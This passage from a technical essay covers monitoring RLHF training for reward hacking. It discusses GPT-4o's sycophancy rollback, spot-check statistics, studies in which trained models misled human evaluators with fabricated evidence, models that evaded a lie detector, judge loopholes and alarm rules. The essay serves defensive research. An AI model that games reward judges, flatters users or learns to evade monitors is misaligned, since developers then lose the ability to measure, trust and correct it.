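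The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The relevance model in Wu and colleagues' experiment had played a similar role by offsetting pressure from the other two models.

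OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good before the release, including those of behavior, and the small share of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Expert testers, who talk with each new model before launch, did not name sycophancy as a problem. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good scores and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

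The A/B test was not fully independent of training. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between paired responses and patterns of use, and thumbs ratings had just been added to the reward. If users tend to approve of flattery, a policy that learns from their approval will do well in both training and the test.

The rollout ended on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It promised to give spot checks more weight and planned an optional early test for some updates. An earlier statement, OpenAI's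 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and in it the company promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

This is one company's account of one failure, written with hindsight. It does not include how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well, so we do not know how many good updates would be delayed by always heeding them. But a vague doubt can prompt a closer look, such as reading 50 responses to users who are angry or mistaken, without deciding the launch.

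### How many responses to read

If a share $p$ of responses exploit a reward head, and readers recognize every exploit they see, the probability that $n$ random readings include at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 2\%$, 50 readings find an exploit with probability 64% and 150 readings with probability 95%.

A spot check that finds no exploits still puts an upper limit on the exploit rate. If $n$ responses are read, the limit $p$ at 95% confidence satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. The limit is about 6% after 50 responses with no exploits and 2% after 150. The responses should come from different prompts, because responses to the same prompt often share a fault and so provide less information than independent ones.

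Readers can use automatic scores to choose which responses to read first. Suppose the tenth of responses with the largest proxy–gold gap contains 80% of the exploits. If 2% of all responses are exploits, 16% of the responses in that tenth are. A reader who checks 18 of them at random then has a 96% chance of finding at least one exploit.

A targeted sample overstates the overall rate unless the team weights it. Each reading should count for the number of responses it represents, which is one divided by its probability of selection. With invented figures for 10,000 responses:

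| Group | Responses | Read | Exploits found | Responses each reading represents | Estimated exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest tenth by gap | 1,000 | 100 | 16 | 10 | 160 |
| All others | 9,000 | 200 | 1 | 45 | 45 |

The estimate is 205 exploits in 10,000 responses, or about 2%, whereas dividing the 17 exploits found by the 300 responses read would give 5.7%. The margin of error is roughly 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 300 responses chosen at random.

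The second group is essential because exploits that both scorers overrate produce no gap between their scores. A team that reads only the responses with the largest gaps will probably never see them. Even if the team read 200 responses from the other nine tenths and found no exploits, that portion could still contain up to about 135.

### Missed faults and false alarms

Readers sometimes flag sound responses and miss bad ones. If 2% of responses are exploits and readers wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones, 150 readings will produce about three correct flags and seven false alarms. A second reader should check each flagged response, and the same readers should also review the starting model's responses to see how often they flag those.

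Disagreement among experts shows how common such errors could be. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether responses met a criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two graders. They passed 77% of criteria overall, and two graders passing criteria at random at that rate would split on 35% of cases. The verdicts are therefore informative, but much less so than agreement on more than three quarters of cases suggests. In HealthBench's own evaluation, physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, about as often as they agreed with the model grader. Outside HealthBench, pathologists reading breast biopsies reached the right classification 75.3% of the time overall and 48% of the time for borderline abnormal cells.

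Consistent differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and the criterion being judged accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from neither, so replacing unusually strict or lenient readers would help little, but adding a second reader would average out some of the noise. Physicians agreed on clearly good responses and split on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a case more than doubled the odds of a split, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving readers the full context would therefore help, but would remove only a small part of the disagreement.

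Overlooked faults are more serious when training makes them harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF has this effect, using two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, while 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF, for 250 questions per task, without knowing which version of the model had written them.

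| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

(The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong.)

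Wen and colleagues found that training barely changed correctness. However, the story model made up more convincing evidence after training, and some faulty programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote. The programming reward was based on only the two simplest tests for each problem, to mimic how the evaluators checked programs. Human judgment is therefore not fully held out when the reward imitates it. Wen and colleagues warned that developers who spot-check a few examples could be misled in the same way.

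Later work casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of a realistic setup, but their paper had not mentioned this limitation.

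Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model, using the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they again cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model but kept the other changes, the model learned little, yet the hacking did not return. The missing information alone therefore does not explain the original result. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming task.

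The measurements of human error remain valid for the outputs that people saw. They show that readers with a few minutes can accept most wrong answers from a model whose reward favored persuasion over accuracy, but not that RLHF usually produces such a model. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on exact correctness misled people far less often, which fits this reading. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that approval and honesty can diverge. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common.

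Spot checks need more readings when readers miss faults. If readers caught every exploit, finding at least one with 95% probability would take about 150 readings at an exploit rate of 2%. If they accept 46.7% of exploits, as they did with wrong story answers before training, it takes about 280, and if they accept 70.2%, about 500. The 3/n limit then applies only to the rate of exploits that readers can recognize.

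### Readers with AI help

An AI assistant can find evidence faster than a person, but it can also pass on its own errors. Jain and colleagues tested several ways of helping raters with the 280 sentences where their AI was least confident. Raters who saw only its search results and quotations from sources improved from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, with no significant gain overall.

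In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the search results and quotations no longer helped them. Their accuracy without help on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A team should therefore retest its assistance as its raters improve.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) also found that people deferred too much. In the first study, 192 people answered hard questions on law, medicine and an invented language while talking with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time and people with its help 71%, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Showing them arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but gave no clear benefit overall. In a second study, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident even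 in the wrong ones. These models are old, but the results support showing readers the evidence without the verdict, especially if the assistant resembles the training judge.

### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

People can label a few hundred responses, while a judge can score tens of thousands. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name, uses the human labels to estimate the judge's average error and subtracts it from the judge's average score. If $f$ is the judge's score, $Y$ the human label, $N$ the number of responses that only the judge scored and $n$ the number that people also labeled, the estimate is

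$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - Y_j)$$

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 responses. People label another 200 at random, on which the judge wrongly passes 27 and wrongly fails 7. It therefore overstates the pass rate by 20/200, or 10 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 70%. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

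where the two variances are those of the judge's error and of its score. The first term usually dominates because $n$ is small, so the method helps most when the judge's errors vary little. A constant error would do no harm, however large. For pass-or-fail judges, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, express the variance in terms of the judge's error rates. With a true pass rate of 70%, their formula gives:

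| Method | Wrong responses that the judge passes | Correct responses that it fails | Margin of error (percentage points) | Human labels needed for the same margin without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | – | – | 6.4 | 200 |
| 200 labels and a lenient judge | 45% | 5% | 5.6 | About 260 |
| 200 labels and a better judge | 10% | 5% | 3.6 | About 600 |

A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot responses. If human preferences were evenly split, the variance would be 0.25 for the labels and about 0.32 for the judge's errors, so the correction would add more noise than it removed. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adjusting the weight given to the judge's scores. Even so, the judge in this example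 could replace at most 13% of the labels, because its squared correlation with the human labels would be only 0.13. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) considers a judge worthwhile at a squared correlation of 0.4 or more and too poor to use below 0.2. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on raw judge scores often found differences that did not exist, and for many measures of agreement this risk was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge with a small bias produces precise but slightly wrong scores, which make the bias look like a real effect in a statistical test.

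The labels have to come from the checkpoint the team is measuring. Suppose a judge always passes 90% of correct responses, but passes 20% of wrong responses early in training and 50% later. If true accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, the judge's pass rate rises from 62% to 72%. Correcting the later figure with the early error rates gives (0.72 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 74%, which is an apparent gain of 14 points when accuracy actually fell by 5.

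*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in a comparison of two models on biology questions. One judge's pass rate was 53 points higher on correct answers than on wrong ones for the first model, but only 18 points higher for the second. Sharing one set of labels between the models produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. Fiedler compared different models rather than checkpoints of one, but a policy that has learned to exploit a judge could cause the same problem.

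The method also assumes that people label a random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions require a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results, though some newer ones allow selective labeling. If a team labels more responses with large gaps, it can weight each judge error by the number of responses it represents, as in the earlier table. Even then, the correction only brings the judge's average into line with the human labels. If hurried readers accept most wrong answers, the corrected average will be a precise estimate of their approval rate, including those mistakes.

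### Reading for discovery, labeling for calibration

Finding unknown faults and measuring known ones require different human work. To find unknown faults, a few experienced people should read without a fixed form, starting with the responses that have the largest gaps and adding some random ones. They should write down anything odd, even if they cannot yet name it. Their counts are a poor estimate of how common a fault is, because their idea of the fault changes as they read.

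For calibration, readers should answer one fixed question about a random or properly weighted sample, with the full context and enough time. The GPT-4o case suggests a way to combine calibration with open-ended reading. Once testers say a model feels off, others can read more responses until they can describe the fault, such as agreeing with a user's false claim. The team can then build an evaluator for that fault and correct its scores using human labels on about 200 responses from the current checkpoint. Later checkpoints need new labels, and readers should keep looking for faults the new evaluator does not measure.

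## When to raise an alarm, and how an evaluator ceases to be held out

A team that logs both an optimized score and a held-out one should decide before training how much divergence between them will make it act. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a bad reading late in an expensive run. It also needs to limit other uses of the held-out score, because every decision based on that score makes the score less independent of training.

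### Measuring the change in the gap

The proxy–gold gap depends on how strict the two judges are and how the rubric is written, so its size is weak evidence of exploitation. For this reason, Yang and colleagues never interpret its size. In their smallest medical runs, dropping 30% of the criteria produced a slightly larger gap than the full rubric (50.7 points against 50.0), but also a higher gold score (18.0 against 16.3). An alarm should therefore respond to the change in the gap since an early checkpoint.

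If both checkpoints answer the same prompts, the team can compute this change for each prompt and then average. Let $p_{i,t}$ and $g_{i,t}$ be the proxy and gold scores on prompt $i$ at checkpoint $t$, and let checkpoint 0 be the reference. Then

$$d_i = (p_{i,t}-g_{i,t})-(p_{i,0}-g_{i,0}), \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ over $n$ prompts. This is a paired standard error. Some prompts produce a large gap at every checkpoint, and subtracting removes that difference between prompts.

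Suppose the gap varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 25 points, and a prompt's gaps at two checkpoints are correlated at 0.6. With 1,000 prompts, the paired standard error of the change in the average gap is 0.7 points. Treating the two checkpoints as separate samples would give 1.1 points, and the team would need 2.5 times as many prompts to reach the same precision. If the policy writes several responses per prompt, the team should average them first and count each prompt once.

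A widening gap is only a reason to read responses, because fixed error rates alone can widen it, as the earlier calculation showed. A gold score that falls while the proxy score rises is stronger evidence and justifies pausing the run.

### Why one bad reading is not enough

A run of 600 steps with a check every 20 steps has 30 checks. If the alarm goes off whenever the gap has grown by more than 1.64 standard errors, each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and a healthy run has a 79% chance of at least one. Requiring several such readings in a row reduces the chance of a false alarm sharply, but less than a simple calculation suggests. When the team compares every check with the same early checkpoint, the noise in that checkpoint's reading affects every later comparison and makes up half of the noise in each.

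| Readings in a row needed for an alarm | False alarm in a healthy run, independent noise | False alarm in a healthy run, half the noise shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 40% |
| 2 | 7% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 4% |

Using the average of four early checkpoints as the reference cuts the shared part of the noise from a half to a fifth. Some shared noise will remain regardless, because every check uses the same prompts, which may not be typical of those the team cares about.

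*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used a rule of this kind. The researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems with a language-model judge as the only reward. Every 10 steps, the policy answered 100 problems twice, and a program compared the answers with the reference to find wrong ones that the judge had accepted. The researchers counted a flaw as exploited once the share of these wrong answers showing it was at least 5 percentage points higher than at the start for two consecutive checks. Measuring from the start kept the judge's initial errors from counting as exploitation.

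A fixed 5-point margin requires stronger evidence for rare faults than for common ones. If about 2% of the 200 answers show a fault, a rise of 5 points is about 3.6 standard errors. If 20% show it, the same rise is 1.25 standard errors. A team that tracks common faults should set the margin in standard errors instead.

### What an alarm costs

Judging from their dataset and schedule, Yang and colleagues used about 64 prompts per step with 16 responses each, so the training judge graded about 20,500 responses in the 20 steps between checks. The gold judge costs roughly 20 times as much per response. If the training judge costs 1 unit per response, running both judges on 1,000 responses for a check costs about 21,000 units. Checking every 20 steps therefore roughly doubles the cost of judging, though not of the whole run.

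Fewer prompts make the checks much cheaper and the alarm only a little later. Suppose exploitation begins at some step and then widens the gap by 1 point every 20 steps. The table uses the standard errors from above and requires two readings in a row above 1.64 standard errors:

| Prompts per check | Steps between checks | Added cost, as a share of the training judge's | Standard error (points) | Typical delay (steps) |
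|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 103% | 0.7 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 51% | 0.7 | 80 |
| 250 | 20 | 26% | 1.4 | 80 |

Using a quarter of the prompts doubles the noise, but the gap keeps growing, so the alarm comes only one check later. Small, frequent checks are therefore more efficient here than large, infrequent ones. This advantage would disappear if the gap stopped widening after a point or two, because a check with 250 prompts might never detect so small a change.

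A delay of 60 to 80 steps mostly wastes computing time, provided that the team has saved earlier checkpoints. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the gold score peaked near step 240, so an alarm 80 steps after the peak would still have saved 280 of the 600 steps. A false alarm takes some hours of reading if the team first inspects the run, but wastes much more time if the team restarts it right away. It therefore makes sense to use a sensitive rule for inspecting a run and a stricter one for stopping it.

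### Signals that need no second judge

Several signals that are easier to measure could show when to run a more demanding check. The KL distance is the oldest, but it can stay small when a policy learns a minor reward hack. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of a sycophantic tone, which barely changes the total distance. The self-internalization gap could also be used if the policy can follow a rubric in its instructions.

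The best-developed alternative is to look for responses that a reward model represents unusually. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model with an information bottleneck, which compresses each response into a short list of numbers before scoring it. Training encourages the model to keep information that predicts human preferences and penalizes it for keeping anything else.

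Their Cluster Separation Index measures how far the policy's responses have moved in this compressed space. An algorithm groups the responses into clusters, finds the center of each cluster and measures the distance from that center to the nearest response by the starting model. With $|C_i|$ responses in cluster $i$ and distance $d_i$,

$$\text{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i$$

Suppose 1,000 responses lie in clusters at a distance of 0.2, which gives an index of 200. If 50 of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 6, the index rises to 490. A small group of strange responses can therefore raise the index sharply while hardly affecting an average score. The index also grows with the number of responses, so each check has to use the same number.

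In a run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. GPT-4 judged most of the outlying responses overoptimized, meaning overcautious, off-target or repetitive. Although the policy was training against the ordinary model, the index had to be computed in InfoRM's compressed space, because outliers in ordinary reward models matched overoptimized responses only weakly. A team using the index would therefore have to train an InfoRM model as well. Miao and colleagues also acknowledge that the index reacts with some delay.

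The index has no natural threshold. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with the share of responses that are statistical outliers. The method measures each response's distance from the center of the starting model's responses, adjusted for their spread in each direction. If the starting model's responses are roughly normally distributed, about 1% of them will have a distance with a p-value below 0.01. Out of 1,000 responses, around 10 outliers would then be expected, and 35 would be a warning. The method partly imposes this normality by filtering out extreme responses first, so a team should measure the actual rate on the starting model.

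In four language models, the share of responses flagged as outliers stayed low early in training and later rose sharply under ordinary reward models. The evidence that these responses are bad comes again from GPT-4, which checked for a few conspicuous faults. A response can be unusual because it is better, and a fluent false statement may not be unusual. Outlier measures are useful for deciding when to run an expensive check, but they cannot replace it.

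Other methods examine the policy's internal activity. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) breaks that activity into features and uses simple classifiers to estimate, at each token, whether the model is exploiting its reward. The signal often appeared before the final output showed the behavior. The results come from one benchmark. The signal's pattern over time differed between models, so each new model would need its own calibration.

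An AI agent can also read the logs. When Wang and colleagues gave general-purpose coding agents the logs from CHERRL, the agents often noticed that exploitation had occurred but misjudged when it began. Some reacted too early to superficial cues, and others reacted only after the exploit had become widespread.

### Deciding where to look before training

Testing a judge for flaws shows what it would wrongly accept, but the policy may never produce most of those responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply two numbers. One is the judge's false-positive rate for a pattern, such as an answer consisting only of an opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The other is how often the starting policy writes that pattern. Multiplied by the number of responses per step, this gives the pattern's exposure:

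$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of responses and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. A pattern that appears in 4% of responses and that the judge accepts 40% of the time has an exposure of 4.1, so the policy should exploit this second pattern first, even though the judge accepts it less often.

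Lyu and colleagues tested this in 36 runs with seven judges. In 12 runs the policy learned to exploit a pattern, and the first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the 12. The policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs, and the delay before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to the exposure.

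Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy contained any of the 14 patterns, too few to matter, so the researchers added the patterns to the fine-tuning data, where they appeared in about a quarter of the examples. In six further runs they added only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data, and exposure again identified the one that the policy exploited first. The policy was small and all the patterns were already known, whereas a larger model may find a flaw that nobody has listed.

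Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. GRPO gives a rewarded response a larger advantage when few others in its group earn a reward, and on hard problems a response that used a trick was often the only one rewarded. Such a response received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have on easy problems. The fixed prompt set should therefore include many prompts the starting policy usually fails. An easy set could show no sign of exploitation while the policy learns to cheat on harder prompts.

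*SimHack* (2026) learns from a few reference runs and simulates the planned run to predict when exploitation will become dominant, which it defines as the first step where at least half of the sampled responses show it. Its predictions also identified prompts that contributed heavily to exploitation, and changing the training prompts accordingly delayed the problem in real runs. Both methods help a team choose prompts, write detectors and direct its readers, but a low prediction does not justify skipping the checks.

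### How choosing on a score inflates it

An evaluator can influence the policy even when it isn't part of the reward. If a team saves the checkpoint with the highest held-out score, tunes the learning rate to raise that score, or rewrites rubric criteria until the score improves, it is selecting for whatever the evaluator scores highly. The resulting score is too high for two reasons, which have different remedies.

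The best checkpoint's score is partly due to luck in the prompts and responses. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent noise, the highest score will be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average. This makes the best score so far a poor reference for an alarm, because the next checkpoint will usually seem worse even if it is just as good. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes this error.

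The other reason is that the evaluator makes its own mistakes. These recur on new prompts, as a reward head's do, so only an evaluator with different errors can reveal them.

Suppose true quality, the evaluator's systematic error and sampling luck each vary between the 20 checkpoints with a standard deviation of 1 point. All three are normal and independent. The best score is then about 3.2 points above the average, and each source contributes a third of that:

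| How the team scores the chosen checkpoint | Apparent lead over the average checkpoint (points) |
|---|---|
| Original evaluator, original prompts | 3.2 |
| Original evaluator, new prompts | 2.2 |
| Evaluator with independent errors, new prompts | 1.1 |
| True quality | 1.1 |

Choosing by the held-out score was still worthwhile because it gained 1.1 points of real quality, but it would be a mistake to report the gain as 3.2. A second evaluator that shares half of the first one's errors would show a lead of about 1.6, so the earlier warnings about shared labels and base models also apply.

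Picking one of 20 checkpoints is weak selection compared with a training run that scores thousands of responses at every batch of steps, but a team may repeat it over dozens of runs and carry the best settings forward each time. Rewriting criteria leaks more information from the evaluator, because a developer who reads its explanations can copy its preferences directly into the reward. Moskovitz and colleagues used outside measures to set targets for their reward components, which made those measures part of how they trained the policy. They would have needed a different measure to judge the final result independently.

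*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) offers a partial remedy for the first kind of error: a way for analysts to consult the same held-out data many times without overfitting to it. In one of the paper's simulations, the labels were random, so no classifier could do better than 50%. An analyst who used the held-out data to choose 500 variables still got a classifier that seemed about 63% accurate on that data.

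The Thresholdout method keeps an open dataset and a reserved one. For each question the analyst asks, a program compares the averages on the two datasets. If they differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, the analyst sees only the open average and learns almost nothing about the reserved data. If they differ by more, the analyst sees the reserved average with random noise added. Each of these noisy answers uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out the analyst needs new data.

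A monitoring team could divide its prompts in the same way. It would use the open prompts for everyday tuning, and a program would reveal the score on the reserved prompts only when it differed from the score on the open ones. This would guard against scores that are high only because of which prompts were chosen, but not against the evaluator's mistakes, which raise the average score on both sets alike.

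### Rejecting models or training on the test

If selecting on an evaluator exerts pressure too, it might seem no better than training on it. The researcher Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that the difference is large. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay about when to train on imperfect measures of good behavior, recounts his example. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.)

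Suppose 10% of a team's ideas for training produce an aligned model, one that behaves as its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the team picks ideas at random and discards every model that fails, then on average 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass out of every 100. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. On average the team has to train between five and six models to get one that passes.

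Now suppose the team adds the test to the training objective, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass it. Training makes that change, every model passes, and the probability stays at about 10%. Rejecting models that fail keeps the test informative because it does not push any model toward passing.

The 50% figure assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that 20% of the ideas work and an even chance that none do. The average is still 10%. If the team keeps drawing until a model passes, the probability that this model is aligned is 69% if some ideas work and 0% if none do, or 35% overall. Ten failures before the first pass would lower this to 19%, because they make it more likely that none of the ideas work. Checkpoints from one run are even less independent than ideas from one team. If the policy has learned a trick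 that the evaluator misses, most late checkpoints will contain it, and rejecting some of them will not help.

The example also assumes that the team learns nothing from the failures. In practice, developers look at why a model failed and adjust the next one. If this raises the pass rate of misaligned models from 10% to 30% without producing more aligned models, a passing model has only a 25% chance of being aligned. The evaluator has then lost much of its value, even though it was never part of the reward.

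The 10% figure for training on the test is closer to a worst case than a prediction. The essay describes an experiment in which the research organization FAR.AI used a lie detector in preference training. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, reinforcement learning produced models that evaded it and lied more than 85% of the time. When the detector caught more than about 80%, or the KL penalty was strong, the models lied less than 25% of the time. Training on a good enough test can therefore improve the behavior it measures, at least in that setting.

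This leads to the essay's reply, which is to train on some measures and reserve others. All preference training already optimizes some imperfect measure of good behavior, so refusing to train on any of them is not an option. What matters is how much training on a measure improves the model and how much information it destroys. The trade-off is easier to see with two tests that have the pass rates above and independent errors. Suppose that training on one raises the share of aligned models to 30%, that training on both raises it to 40%, and that every model passes a test it trained on:

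| Strategy | Aligned before testing | Aligned among models that pass | Average models trained per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve both tests | 10% | 90% | 11 |
| Train on one, reserve the other | 30% | 79% | 3 |
| Train on both | 40% | 40% | 1 |

The ranking depends on the invented shares, but a team could realistically face the choice between the top two rows. A team that can do 11 runs should reserve both tests. A team that can do only three will probably do better by training on one of the tests. Training on both gives the best single model before testing, but the team then can't tell whether that model is good.

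The essay also relays a suggestion from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. If developers train against a fixed detector of internal activity, they can probably build a new detector afterwards and use it for evaluation. If they keep retraining the detector during the run, they may drive the model toward internal states that no such detector can read. For attribute scores, this suggests keeping a replacement evaluator that is never used in the cycle of failure and repair.

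### After an alarm

The easiest first step is to pause the run and score the suspect checkpoint on new prompts. If the change in scores disappears, it was probably due to chance. If it remains, reading selected responses can show which scorer has failed. The team should replace a failed held-out evaluator and continue the run, but pausing is not enough if the optimized head has failed.

Returning to the last checkpoint before the alarm is usually not enough. In the cost example, exploitation began 60 to 80 steps earlier. Lyu and colleagues' results also suggest that if the policy writes a trick three times as often at the chosen checkpoint as it did at the start, the trick should return in about a third of the time. Counting how often the trick appears at several earlier checkpoints shows how far back to go.

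Continuing from the same checkpoint with the same head would repeat the problem, but repairing one flaw may only expose the next. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the first pattern the policy had exploited. In both runs, another pattern emerged, only 10 steps later than the original in one and 20 in the other. After a repair, the team should recompute the exposure of the remaining patterns before resuming.

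The essay warns that simply penalizing detected misbehavior is likely to teach the policy forms of it that are harder to detect. This risk applies to adding the held-out evaluator to the reward, which is the most tempting repair because the evaluator has just detected the fault. The essay's gentler options include fixing the task that allowed the misbehavior, discarding flagged responses instead of penalizing them, and describing the fault in general terms and training the model on a principle that rules it out. Discarding responses also selects against what the evaluator flags, and the essay leaves open whether it is better than a penalty.

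If the team adds the evaluator to the reward, its curve is no longer a held-out measurement from that step on. The team then needs another evaluator with different sources of error, and should run it on saved responses from earlier checkpoints, since a curve that starts after the repair has no baseline.

The most thorough repair is to collect new preferences on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimize the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of this process. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. They trained a much smaller reward model on these comparisons, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it.

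Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but some remained after the fourth, and most methods gained little after the third. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its start. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at large distances if the policy restarted from the original model each round. Training the reward model on the comparisons from every round worked best. Training it on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also gave better results than the first round, so the improvement came partly from training on responses like those the reward model would score, not only from having more data.

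The starting point for each round mattered as much as the data. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Mixing the weights of the latest policy with those of its starting point worked better on average but did not fix the worst cases. A restart discards useful training along with the exploit, so a team may still prefer a recent checkpoint if it catches the problem early, but probably should not if it catches it late.

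These were small models, and the gold model that measured the result had also supplied the preferences, as in Coste and colleagues' ensemble experiment, so learning its mistakes counted as success. A team that relabels data with its held-out judge has the same problem, even if the judge never scores a response during training. The team needs a different judge to find out whether the relabeling worked.
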